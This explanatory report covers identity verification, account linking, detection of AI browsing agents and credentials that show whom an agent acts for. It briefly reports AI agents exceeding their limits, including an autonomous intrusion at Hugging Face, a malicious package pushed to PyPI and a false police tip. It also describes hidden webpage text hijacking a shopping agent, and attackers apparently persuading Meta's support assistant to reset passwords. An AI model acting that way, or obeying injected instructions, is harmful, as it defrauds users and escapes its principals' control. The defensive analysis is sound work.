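Honest people can fail a complete check at several points. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five complete systems with 3,991 people, who used their own phones in their own surroundings. Four systems wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of participants, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One of the four rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than average.

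The study ran from August 2023 to April 2024, and products have probably improved since then. However, its figures exclude everyone who gave up partway, some of them for technical reasons. Neither this study nor the low-light test measured how many impostors the systems would have caught.

### Why most flagged applicants can be honest

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for accounts and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are fraudulent. The check catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. Few of the products in the DHS tests did that well.

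| Applicants | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| All | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 19% of the flagged applicants are frauds, because honest applicants outnumber frauds by 199 to one. If the platform rejected everyone it flagged, it would turn away about four honest applicants for every fraud.

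The check is still useful because it reduces the share of fraudulent applicants from one in 200 to about one in 3,900 among those who pass. But somebody has to review the 24,650 flagged cases, which would take about 4,100 hours at ten minutes each.

For half of the flags to be right, the platform would have to cut wrongful flags from 2% to about 0.5% without missing any more frauds. The share of correct flags also depends on how common fraud is. If 5% of applicants were fraudulent, about 71% of flags would be right with the same software, but the platform would let in 2,500 frauds instead of 250.

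All these figures hold only if everybody applies once. Repeated attempts improve a fraudster's chances of passing, though a forgery that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. A platform can limit attempts only if it recognises that they come from the same party.

Reviewers can check flagged cases against a list of warning signs that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published in November 2024, in an alert to financial institutions about deepfakes. The signs include photographs that don't fit the customer's stated age, identity documents that contradict each other, device locations that don't match the documents, and customers who try to change the method of communication during a live check because of suspicious technical glitches.

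None of these signs proves fraud, because honest people also travel, keep old photographs and have bad internet connections. But a sign can be useful even if most frauds don't show it. Suppose one of them appears in 40% of the fraudulent cases on the reviewers' pile and in 4% of the honest ones. It would pick out 1,900 frauds and 796 honest applicants, so about 70% of the cases with the sign would be frauds, compared with 19% of the whole pile. The reviewers could start with those cases, although the other 2,850 frauds would remain in the rest of the pile.

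### Instagram's support assistant

A platform that detects false documents and faces well at sign-up can still let attackers in through account recovery. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. On the last weekend of May, attackers took over the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. They posted pro-Iranian images and messages there, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

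Meta has confirmed the attack but explains it differently from early reports, which said that the attackers had tricked the assistant into helping them. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the company says that the AI tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. The system failed to check that the email address given by the person asking for help matched the one on the account, so it sent password reset links to people who did not own the accounts.

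Meta has an interest in defending its assistant, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the conversation with the assistant contributed. The remedy is much the same either way. The rule that reset links go only to an address already on the account belongs in ordinary code, where nothing typed to an assistant can change it. Making the assistant more suspicious would be a poor substitute. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI support bots, much like human support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion. AI systems that process identity documents carry a related risk, because text in a submitted document may influence what the system does.

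The attackers had more time than the first reports suggested. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) to affected users dates the incident from 17 April to 31 May, or 44 days. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general the incident had potentially affected 20,225 people. That figure is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset passwords through the tool were probably the accounts' rightful owners.

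Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. Although the recovery process had failed, the attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, as well as the password.

For everyone else, the account record still described the owner while a stranger was using the account. Few people would have believed that the Obama White House had started posting Iranian propaganda, but an ordinary user whose account had sent fraudulent messages to friends would have had a harder time convincing them that someone else had written the messages, at least until Meta's notice arrived in June.

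## Detecting automated and linked accounts after sign-up

The hacked Instagram accounts still carried their owners' names, and a stricter check at sign-up would not have changed that. It also would not help when an owner sells an account, shares the password or hands the account to an AI agent. To notice such a change, a platform has to monitor the account's activity.

Much fraud happens in accounts that looked fine at sign-up. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells fraud detection, attributes 17% of the fraud it recorded in 2025 to account takeover, according to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025*. The company's press release, *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026), adds that the rate of attacks on logins at online shops rose 216% in a year. The largest category, at 38%, was first-party fraud, in which customers cheat under their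 own names, for instance by falsely disputing a charge. A stricter sign-up check would do little about account takeover or first-party fraud. It might catch more synthetic identities, which combine details stolen from several people, but these made up only 11% of the fraud.

### What a platform can observe

| Family of signal | Examples | What it may suggest | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
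| Device and network | Browser version, screen size, fonts, network address | Somebody other than the owner is using the account | The owner has a new phone or is on holiday |
| Timing and behaviour | Typing rhythm, mouse movement, pauses | Software is operating the account | The owner uses a password manager or a screen reader |
| Contact and payment details | A phone number, address or card that other accounts also use | One party runs several accounts | A family shares a card |
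| Links between accounts | Accounts that pay, refer or praise each other | The accounts act in concert | The owners are friends |

Browsers send websites details about themselves so that pages display properly. A platform can combine these details into a browser fingerprint, which is often distinctive enough to recognise a returning device. The message that opens an encrypted connection also varies between programs, so a platform can learn something about a visitor's software before the page has loaded.

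Behaviour matters because a thief's payments can look normal in size and timing. BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection, recommends watching the whole session rather than just the login and the payment. It says AI agents lack human habits such as hesitating on unfamiliar screens, rereading text and correcting typing errors.

### From signals to a risk score

Every signal in the table has an innocent explanation, so platforms combine several into a risk score. One simple method starts with the odds that any given login is bad, based on how common the misuse is, and multiplies those odds by a factor for each signal. The factor is the share of bad logins that show the signal divided by the share of good logins that show it.

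Suppose a thief is behind one login in 1,000. A new device appears in 60% of thieves' logins and 6% of owners', so it multiplies the odds of theft by ten. A new location appears in 50% and 5%, which is another factor of ten. A request to change the payout bank account appears in 40% and 2%, a factor of 20.

| What the platform has seen (invented figures) | Chance that a thief is logged in |
|---|---|
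| A login | 0.1% |
| A login from a new device | 1% |
| The same, from a new location | 9% |
| The same, with a request to change the payout account | 67% |

The 67% figure is too high if the signals often occur together among honest customers. For example, some people lose their phones while travelling and buy replacements abroad. If 20% of owners with a new device are also in a new location, the location multiplies the odds by only 2.5, and the final chance falls from 67% to 33%. Machine-learning systems can learn such overlaps from past cases, but most past cases involved humans. Davidovic and Tourpe, quoted in Biometric Update, warn that fraud models based on human behaviour become ineffective when agents start the transactions.

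The platform then matches its response to the score. It might ignore a 1% risk, delay payouts at 9%, and send the case to a human reviewer at 67%. It can also require a step-up check, a further identity check triggered by a risky action or signal after sign-up. Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* describes one vendor's software, which detects automation, scores the risk, and asks for a liveness check in riskier situations, such as before a large payout or a change in who controls the account.

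To confirm that the person who passes a step-up check is the account's owner, the platform also has to compare their face with one it recorded earlier. A platform that collected only an email address at sign-up has no earlier face for comparison, so its check can identify the current user but cannot show that they are the original owner.

Human review is too expensive for small payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and calculated that one human review costs 143 times as much, or about a dollar. Reviewing accounts instead of payments is more practical, since an account that makes 10,000 payments of that size moves $70. But the reviewer may find nothing wrong with anyone's identity, because in six of the benchmark's 20 classes of fraud, the other party is who it claims to be. A genuine seller can deliver the service and still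 overcharge the agent.

### Linking accounts

Account linking means working out which accounts one party probably controls. The platform looks for accounts that share an attribute, such as a device or a card, and follows these connections from one account to the next. Suppose six customers of an online marketplace have the following records.

| Account | Device | Card | Network | Review of a new shop |
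|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | D1 | K1 | N1 | Monday, 9:02 |
| Ben | D1 | K2 | N2 | Monday, 9:07 |
| Cleo | D2 | K2 | N3 | Monday, 9:11 |
| Dev | D2 | K3 | N4 | Monday, 9:16 |
| Elle | D3 | K3 | N5 | Monday, 9:20 |
| Femi | D4 | K4 | N5 | None |

Accounts that look ordinary individually can be linked through shared devices and payment cards. For example, the accounts of Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Elle each have their own email address, a few months of purchases and one enthusiastic review. Ana and Ben have used the same device, Ben and Cleo the same card, Cleo and Dev the same device, and Dev and Elle the same card. These four connections link Ana to Elle, even though the two share no device or card. All five accounts praised the same new shop within 18 minutes, as they would in a small Sybil attack.

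Coincidence is a poor explanation for all five reviews appearing on the same day. If one customer in 1,000 reviews this shop on a given day and they all decide independently, the chance that the other four review it on the same day as Ana is one in a trillion. But people who share devices and cards rarely decide independently, and Ana may have recommended the shop to her family. The calculation rules out five strangers, but the accounts could still belong to either a fraudster or a family.

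Femi is connected to the others only through network N5, which might belong to a student hall. If the platform treats every shared attribute as proof of common control, Femi will lose an account because of something a neighbour did. This problem grows quickly with network size. A card shared by two accounts produces one pair, while a campus network with 3,000 accounts produces about 4.5 million, nearly all of them pairs of strangers. A sensible platform therefore gives more weight to rare shared attributes than to common ones, and adds further weight when the accounts also act together.

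A platform that links accounts by rare attributes can still mistake a household for one person, because its members share cards, devices and an address. Before closing any accounts, the platform could ask the holder of each suspicious one for a live selfie. A family of five can provide five different faces, which one person cannot do without recruiting others to pose as account holders. This puts honest families through an extra check, which is much better than banning a parent for what a teenager did.

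Linking accounts can also make misuse unprofitable without revealing anyone's name. Someone who pays $1 each for 100 accounts and earns $20 from each makes a profit of $1,900. If the platform recognises that the accounts are linked and closes them all when each has earned 50 cents, the owner loses $50.

### Telling browsing agents from people

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a website can recognise an AI agent that operates a web browser. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and asked 56 undergraduates to do the same tasks on their own computers. They then trained a program, called a classifier, to decide whether each session came from a person or from one of the seven agents.

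The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the classifier finds every session in a category and never applies the label wrongly. Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82, partly because three of the agents could produce the same fingerprint when they ran on the same computer. Behaviour alone scored 0.999. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and the students typed more slowly and less evenly than any agent. However, two agents pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, so BioCatch's claim about typing errors may be of little use to a platform.

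Behaviour and browser fingerprints together gave a perfect score, but the test included only about 110 human sessions. A classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test that small. On a platform with a million human visits a day, it would wrongly flag 27,000 a day.

Other teams also got high scores under controlled conditions:

- Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers, and identified all of them correctly from complete sessions.
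- Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, used only technical details of the connection and browser. They reached 99.3% accuracy with all the details but only 60% with network information alone, which could not separate agents running on the same network. Their human visits came from the researchers' own machines.
- Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four detectors that knew only two categories, human and bot. Three of them passed between 30% and 39% of 1,025 real agent sessions as human. When the researchers added a category for agents and supplied examples, their detectors found every agent.

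Choudhary and colleagues tested one AI model with one piece of automation software and concluded that their detectors were recognising traces of the software rather than of the model's reasoning, so their result may not apply to agents built differently. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) examined this problem more directly in *Known By Their Actions*. They had 14 AI models browse through the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser, and trained a classifier to identify which model was browsing. The study did not include human users.

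Scores fell in all these experiments when the researchers changed the conditions or gave the classifier less to work with.

| Experiment | Best score | What changed | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, behaviour only | 0.999 | A task absent from the training data | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Wang and colleagues, behaviour and browser | 1.00 | A task absent from the training data | 0.93 to 0.97 |
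| Kang and colleagues | 1.00 | Only the first three requests to the website | Just above 0.60 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.96 | A different harness | Close to chance |

The scores of 0.93 to 0.97 are probably too high, because the agents ran on the same few computers throughout and the classifier could partly have been recognising the computers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents and people might share browser fingerprints outside the experiment, though they shared none in the data.

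None of these scores measures how well a website would recognise a new agent. The classifier in *FP-Agent* can only assign sessions to its existing categories, so it would label a new agent as an old one or as a person. Kang and colleagues did not test new agents or later versions of the ones they studied.

Lugoloobi and colleagues came closest to such a test. They left each model out of the training data in turn and checked whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Most models scored above 0.60 and the best reached 0.84, which is still far too unreliable for closing accounts. The model that was easiest to identify when included in the training data scored below 0.5 in three of four tests when left out.

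Better training data would help, but most websites cannot collect enough of it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that agents can reach a website by nearly all the same routes as people and ordinary bots, and that companies that see a lot of web traffic may have an advantage in telling them apart. But even Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested against its free bot controls. Cloudflare lists that agent in its directory of verified bots, so it was probably caught because it identified itself.

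These results are for agents from early and mid-2026. Wang and colleagues expect behavioural signals to weaken as agents act more like people, so detectors will need regular retraining and new tests.

### When customers use agents too

Even a perfect detector of agents would not show which ones were committing fraud. LexisNexis Risk Solutions reports that agent traffic on its network rose 450% between January and December 2025, mainly in card payments and in logins at gaming and gambling sites. The company found "no indication of malicious intent" in this traffic. In a November 2026 press release for a product that detects agents, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) reported growth of more than 750% in the first half of 2026.

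These figures come from a vendor that benefits if businesses worry about agents. If both describe the same kind of traffic, they imply growth of about 47 times in 18 months. But neither press release gives the number of agent visits or their share of all traffic, so agent traffic could still be small if it started from almost nothing.

Even so, automation becomes a weaker sign of fraud as lawful use grows. Suppose a thief is behind one login in 1,000, and 90% of thieves' logins look automated but only 1% of owners' do. Automation then multiplies the odds of theft by 90, raising the chance from 0.1% to about 8%. If agent use raises the owners' figure to 30%, the factor drops to three and the chance rises only to 0.3%, even though the detector recognises automation as well as before.

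*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a rule based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. The paper argues that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, which its behaviour does not reveal. Similarly, a thief and a customer may use the same shopping agent to order the same shoes, and the two orders differ in who gave the instruction.

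Lawful agents can also make account linking less reliable. Some agents run on their provider's computers, and in *FP-Agent*, about 97% of one such agent's sessions had the same browser fingerprint. If the provider's customers all get similar machines, thousands of unrelated people could look like one person with thousands of accounts. A platform that knows about the provider can ignore the shared fingerprint, but it then loses a way to detect someone who runs many accounts through that provider.

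Blocking every agent would avoid these problems, but it would also block honest customers who use agents. Fayolle and colleagues note that a website's operator may want to let an agent book a train ticket while keeping other bots out. This is easier when agents identify themselves, but LexisNexis Risk Solutions says that most personal agents do not. It adds that control may pass between a person and an agent during one visit, so a single label for the whole session can be wrong for part of it.

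A platform can also judge an account by what it does, regardless of who operates it. PyPI's systems removed a malicious package and a GitHub maintainer rejected malicious code, though neither had identified an AI agent as the source. This approach works best when the act itself is recognizably harmful. A fraudulent purchase made with a stolen login may look the same as a legitimate one until the account's owner complains.

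### From a flagged account to a responsible party

Detection can show that an intruder is automated without showing who is responsible for it, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to BioCatch, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its speed, scale and pattern were clearly not human. The intruder had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could therefore announce that an autonomous AI agent had entered its systems, but confirmation that OpenAI's models were responsible came later, from OpenAI.

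LexisNexis Risk Solutions acknowledges the same limit when promoting its product. It says that detecting an agent does not show who the agent acts for or whether anyone authorised it. The admission is credible because the company would gain from claiming its product could do more.

Linking accounts helps an investigator identify the person behind them. In the marketplace example, the police could ask the issuer of card K2 who holds it, which would give them a lead on both Ben's and Cleo's accounts. If one of the five accounts had passed a document check, the name on the document would be a lead on the other four. But the cardholder may be a front, or a theft victim who has never heard of the shop.

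## Credentials that show for whom an agent acts

An investigator who starts from a shared card or a browser fingerprint has to work backwards to find out who sent the agent. That work would be easier if the agent had shown at the outset who sent it, in a form the platform could check. The payments industry calls this approach "know your agent", after "know your customer". It gives platforms an alternative to treating every agent as an intruder.

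The agent would present an agent credential, a cryptographically signed statement of which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want other parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions it needs. Most organisations are far from this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, a log of its use does not show which one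 acted.

### A purchase with a $200 limit

Suppose Maria wants an agent to replace her broken coffee machine for at most $200. South and colleagues would build the delegation on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, protocols that already let people log in to one website using their account on another. Their design uses signed tokens, small pieces of data that software can check.

1. Maria logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her.
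2. She registers the agent with the provider and gets a second token, which identifies the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It allows this agent to buy one coffee machine for up to $200 by midnight on Friday, and gives an address where shops can check whether she has cancelled it.
4. On Wednesday the agent finds a machine for $180. It signs the order with its own private key and sends it to the shop with the tokens.
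5. The shop checks the signatures, the expiry date, the price and whether Maria has cancelled.
6. The shop accepts the order and logs it together with the tokens.

If Maria later disputes the order, the shop can show that she authorised this agent to place it. If the agent had used her password, the shop's log would have shown only her name. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens, developed by the OpenID Foundation, that record the user and the agent in separate fields. A payments firm that used them could tell whether a payment came from Maria or her agent.

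How reliably a credential identifies the person behind an agent depends on the identity on which the delegation rests. South and colleagues would allow either a more robust digital identity or just an email account. If it were just an email account, the shop would have a valid chain of signatures leading to an address that anyone could have opened.

The shop would refuse a $240 machine, but a limit on total spending is harder to enforce. If the agent orders a $180 machine from each of two shops, both see a valid token and an acceptable price, and Maria pays $360. Someone who sees both orders, such as her payment company, has to keep a running total. The agent could also keep buying from a shop for up to an hour after Maria cancels the token if the shop updates its list of cancelled tokens once an hour.

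Maria also has to express the limit in a form that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They suggest having an AI model translate the instructions into precise rules, which the user then reviews. These rules would mainly limit what the agent can reach, such as particular accounts or files, because software can enforce such limits even after someone has tricked the model. The review is a weak point because users may miss translation mistakes, and people who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

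### What each scheme ties together

Several groups have proposed credentials for agents, and the proposals differ mainly in what the credentials connect. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID would link to information such as known incidents and the company running the system, but it need not name the user. They chose instances because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

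In one scenario described by Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent place scam calls through several other agents. Each of these has an ID that links back to the original agent, so the police can trace the calls to the AI company and, perhaps with a warrant, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage without IDs by tracing network addresses, and that the IDs might only save time.

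Lin and colleagues have designed and prototyped Binding Agent ID, which ties a verified person to an agent's program code. They point out that a key shows only that someone has it, not who is operating the agent or whether its program has changed. In their design, the agent checks its owner's biometrics before acting, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) records who owns each agent. The agent also proves mathematically that it is running the registered program, without revealing the program.

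According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), the program matters because some existing proposals would let an operator register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. Part of the paper's solution is to compare the agent's behaviour over time with its registered profile. This may be hard to do reliably, because the classifiers that recognised browsing agents did much worse when conditions changed.

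*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address, and the agent signs its requests and includes that address in them. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise, limit or block that address on later visits. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, unlike the labels many bots already give themselves, which anyone can copy.

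A valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future standard and, for privacy reasons, discourage keys tied to individual people. If the coffee order carried only a Web Bot Auth signature, the shop would learn nothing about Maria.

Web Bot Auth and a delegation token would therefore work well together. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, for example, a signature from Perplexity would have added the company's name to a record that listed only the customer.

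Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted Meunier and Major's draft by 1 September 2026 but had not yet submitted it for approval. The blog post *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April as the group's target date for submitting it. It also reports that Cloudflare, where Meunier works, already checks these signatures in its security products.

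Davidovic and Tourpe describe two payment-network schemes, Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite, which register agents and give them signatures and network tokens so that merchants can distinguish them from malicious bots. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties an agent's actions to a signed mandate that sets out who is acting, within what limits and under what conditions. The payments company Stripe lets agents use a customer's approved payment methods without seeing the card details. When Davidovic and Tourpe wrote in April 2026, adoption was limited and Mastercard's suite was just launching.

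Amazon has an interest on both sides of this question. It blocks other companies' shopping agents from its store, but its own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases for customers on other companies' websites.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the global system of identifiers for legal entities, proposes Agent Mandate Credentials for agents that work for businesses. These would show which organisation an agent belongs to and what authority it has, without registering the agent itself as a legal entity. GLEIF would benefit because the credentials build on its identifiers.

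NIST has not yet produced a scheme. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a concept paper its cybersecurity centre published in February 2026 covers authentication, authorisation, non-repudiation (preventing people from denying what they authorised), governance and hidden instructions that hijack agents, but gives no guidance on implementation. A US government initiative launched the same month aims to develop standards on these topics that let different systems work together.

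| Scheme | What it ties together | State |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems (Chan and colleagues) | One session of an AI system and information about it | Proposal, 2024 |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | A user, an agent and a limited grant of authority | Proposal built on widely used protocols, 2025 |
| Binding Agent ID (Lin and colleagues) | A verified person and the agent's program | Prototype, December 2025 |
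| Web Bot Auth | A web request and the address where the signer publishes its keys | Draft standard, September 2026, with some use |
| Payment networks' schemes and AP2 | A payment, a recognised agent and the customer's mandate | Pilots and early products, April 2026 |
| Agent Mandate Credentials (GLEIF) | An agent and the organisation it acts for | Proposal, August 2026 |
| NIST's work | No scheme yet | Concept paper, February 2026 |

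In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such frameworks would be effective or practical at scale. The table gives little reason to revise that view, except for Web Bot Auth and the payment schemes.

### Payments that agents start

Payment systems have to treat the same instruction in the same way every time, while an AI model can respond differently to identical requests. Davidovic and Tourpe would deal with this conflict by dividing a payment into three layers:

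- Intent: the agent interprets what the user wants, compares the options and proposes a payment.
- Control: software with fixed rules checks the proposal against the user's mandate, spending limits, sanctions lists and other requirements, and rejects anything that fails.
- Settlement: the payment system carries out the approved instruction exactly as it stands, and the payment becomes final.

In Maria's case, the agent chooses the coffee machine in the intent layer, and the control layer enforces the $200 limit. A misleading product page might lead the agent to choose a bad machine, but it could not make the control layer approve a $240 purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle and acknowledge that not all existing payment systems work this way.

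The division protects the limit much better than the choices made within it. Maria could still end up with a $199 machine she hates. Mistakes can also add up, since a company that gives 1,000 agents $200 each has put $200,000 at risk. If all the agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake at the same time. Davidovic and Tourpe worry about this on a larger scale, where many agents send payments at the same moment and strain the payment system.

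Their note also points out that most payment rules require a payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. This is a difficulty here because Maria authorised a range of possible purchases, not this particular machine from this shop. Davidovic and Tourpe think the law needs a broader concept of authorisation, based on mandates that others can verify. They also recommend human approval for large or risky payments, though they note that the delay can cause problems. For a coffee machine, waiting for approval would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

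In the IMF note, Davidovic and Tourpe ask regulators to consider the implications of moving from "know your customer" to "know your agent", and say explicitly that they are not prescribing policy. PYMNTS overstates their position by reporting that the note calls on regulators to make that move.

### Five gaps, and agents that delegate to agents

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

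- Intent: an agent can hold valid credentials while following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a webpage. Secure hardware can prove that the right program is running, but it will run a hijacked agent just as faithfully.
- Chains of delegation: when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action.
- Integrity of the identity: an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential, and one agent can pose as another.
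- Oversight and enforcement: organisations in one survey reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Strict rules can make this worse by driving employees to use unapproved agents that nobody monitors.
- Running costs: checking credentials takes computing power, and researchers still need to measure the cost for large fleets of agents.

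Chains of delegation matter most for accountability. Suppose Maria's agent asks a specialist shopping agent to find the coffee machine, and the specialist asks a third agent to place the order. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received. If Maria's agent authorizes the specialist to spend up to $150, the specialist may authorize the third agent to spend $150 or less. If the specialist authorizes $500 instead, the shop can detect this only by checking the whole chain back to Maria.

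Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for doing this. Companies also describe permissions differently. Software may be unable to determine whether permission to buy "kitchen equipment" is narrower than permission to buy "household goods", so it cannot check whether an agent has passed on too much authority.

Even a standard that compared each grant with the one before it would not protect Maria's budget, because her agent could grant $150 each to two specialists. Each grant is below her $200 budget, but together they total $300. As with the two shops, somebody has to keep a running total across the whole chain.

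If something goes wrong, an investigator may need to match logs from three companies, and these logs have no standard format. Only 24.4% of organisations in the survey said they could see all communication between their agents.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone will not close the five gaps. This is convincing for intent, because a signature cannot show why an agent acted, but less convincing for delegation, where much of what is missing is an agreed format for permissions and logs. South and colleagues had already outlined part of a solution in 2025. The receiving agent would restate the limits in terms its own system can enforce, and the user or the first agent would approve the restated limits. In the meantime, a cautious shop can choose to deal only with agents the customer authorised directly.

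### Valid credentials and bad conduct

A valid credential proves that an agent controls a key and that somebody granted it authority, but not that the agent will behave well. If Claude Mythos 5 had signed its requests to PyPI, the registry could have identified Anthropic, but the package would have been just as malicious.

Still, if the false murder tip in Philadelphia had carried a signature leading to Anthropic, the police could have called the company on the first day instead of waiting for it to come forward. But they would first have had to notice the tip, because credentials make misuse easier to trace but do little to help detect it.

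A narrow grant of authority can also limit the harm when an agent goes wrong. Suppose hidden text on a webpage causes Maria's agent to try to buy a gift card for a stranger. All the signatures would be valid, but the shop would refuse the order because her token covers only a coffee machine. If she had authorised any purchase up to $200, the shop could accept the order and she could lose up to that amount.

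Delegation tokens can also be stolen. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists stolen and compromised IDs among the limitations of such schemes. Some newer tokens work only with a fresh signature from the agent's private key, so a thief can't use a copied token alone. A thief who also obtains the key could spend Maria's $200 until the token expires or she cancels it. A thief with her password could do anything she can do on the account. This difference in potential harm is a strong argument for delegation tokens over stored logins.

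Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The provider removes the key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, which in the draft's example can take a day. Somebody who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse the signature. If the signature covers only the website's name, it will work for any request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare, according to *web-bot-auth*, recommends about a minute. A shorter lifetime is safer, but valid requests are more likely to fail if the agent's and website's clocks disagree.

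Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people whose IDs others have misused. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive. Users can also lend their IDs. Someone who would pass an identity check for a stranger might also sign a delegation for the stranger's agent, which recreates the problem of human fronts.

### Agents that present no credential

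A dishonest agent can present no credential instead of stealing a key. It can also abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents this, and say that their protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A new address is a pseudonym that is easy to get, so a website should be as slow to trust it as a marketplace is to trust a new seller.

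Credentials therefore help only if platforms refuse or limit agents that have none. Chan and colleagues favour limits, such as a cap on how quickly an agent without an ID can make financial transactions. They would still let such agents use services, partly because IDs have drawbacks and risks.

To apply such a limit, the platform has to distinguish agents without credentials from people without them. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request does not show whether a person or a program sent it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested requiring IDs from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA. But the best agents now solve most basic puzzles, so this would mainly catch weaker agents. Personhood credentials, which prove that somebody is a real person without naming them, might eventually work better.

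A platform can avoid the problem by limiting what users can do if they have neither a credential nor a verified account. If a shop allows these users three orders a day, few people will notice the limit, but an agent will need 100 accounts to place 300 orders in a day. The shop then needs identity checks or account linking to detect that one party controls all the accounts (a Sybil attack), so agent credentials can add to these defences but cannot replace them.

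Developers of honest agents also need a reason to identify them. Agents that identify themselves can currently get blocked for it, as probably happened to the one agent that Cloudflare's free bot controls fully stopped. If such agents mostly get blocked, developers will stop identifying them. Platforms could offer something in return, such as higher limits or fewer puzzles.

A strict requirement would also exclude some honest users. Otsuka and colleagues note that hobbyists and small organisations often lack the means to manage credentials, so the requirement would sort agents by their owners' resources rather than by how trustworthy the agents are. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But if IDs were free and unlimited, an abuser could get a new one every day, so the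 service would have to tie each ID to something harder to replace, such as a verified person.

Payments are the most promising place to require credentials. A card network can refuse a payment that comes without a mandate, and an agent can't pay by card without going through the network. A public forum that blocked unsigned requests would lose most of its human members, because people don't sign their requests either.

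## Who answers when an agent gets past a check

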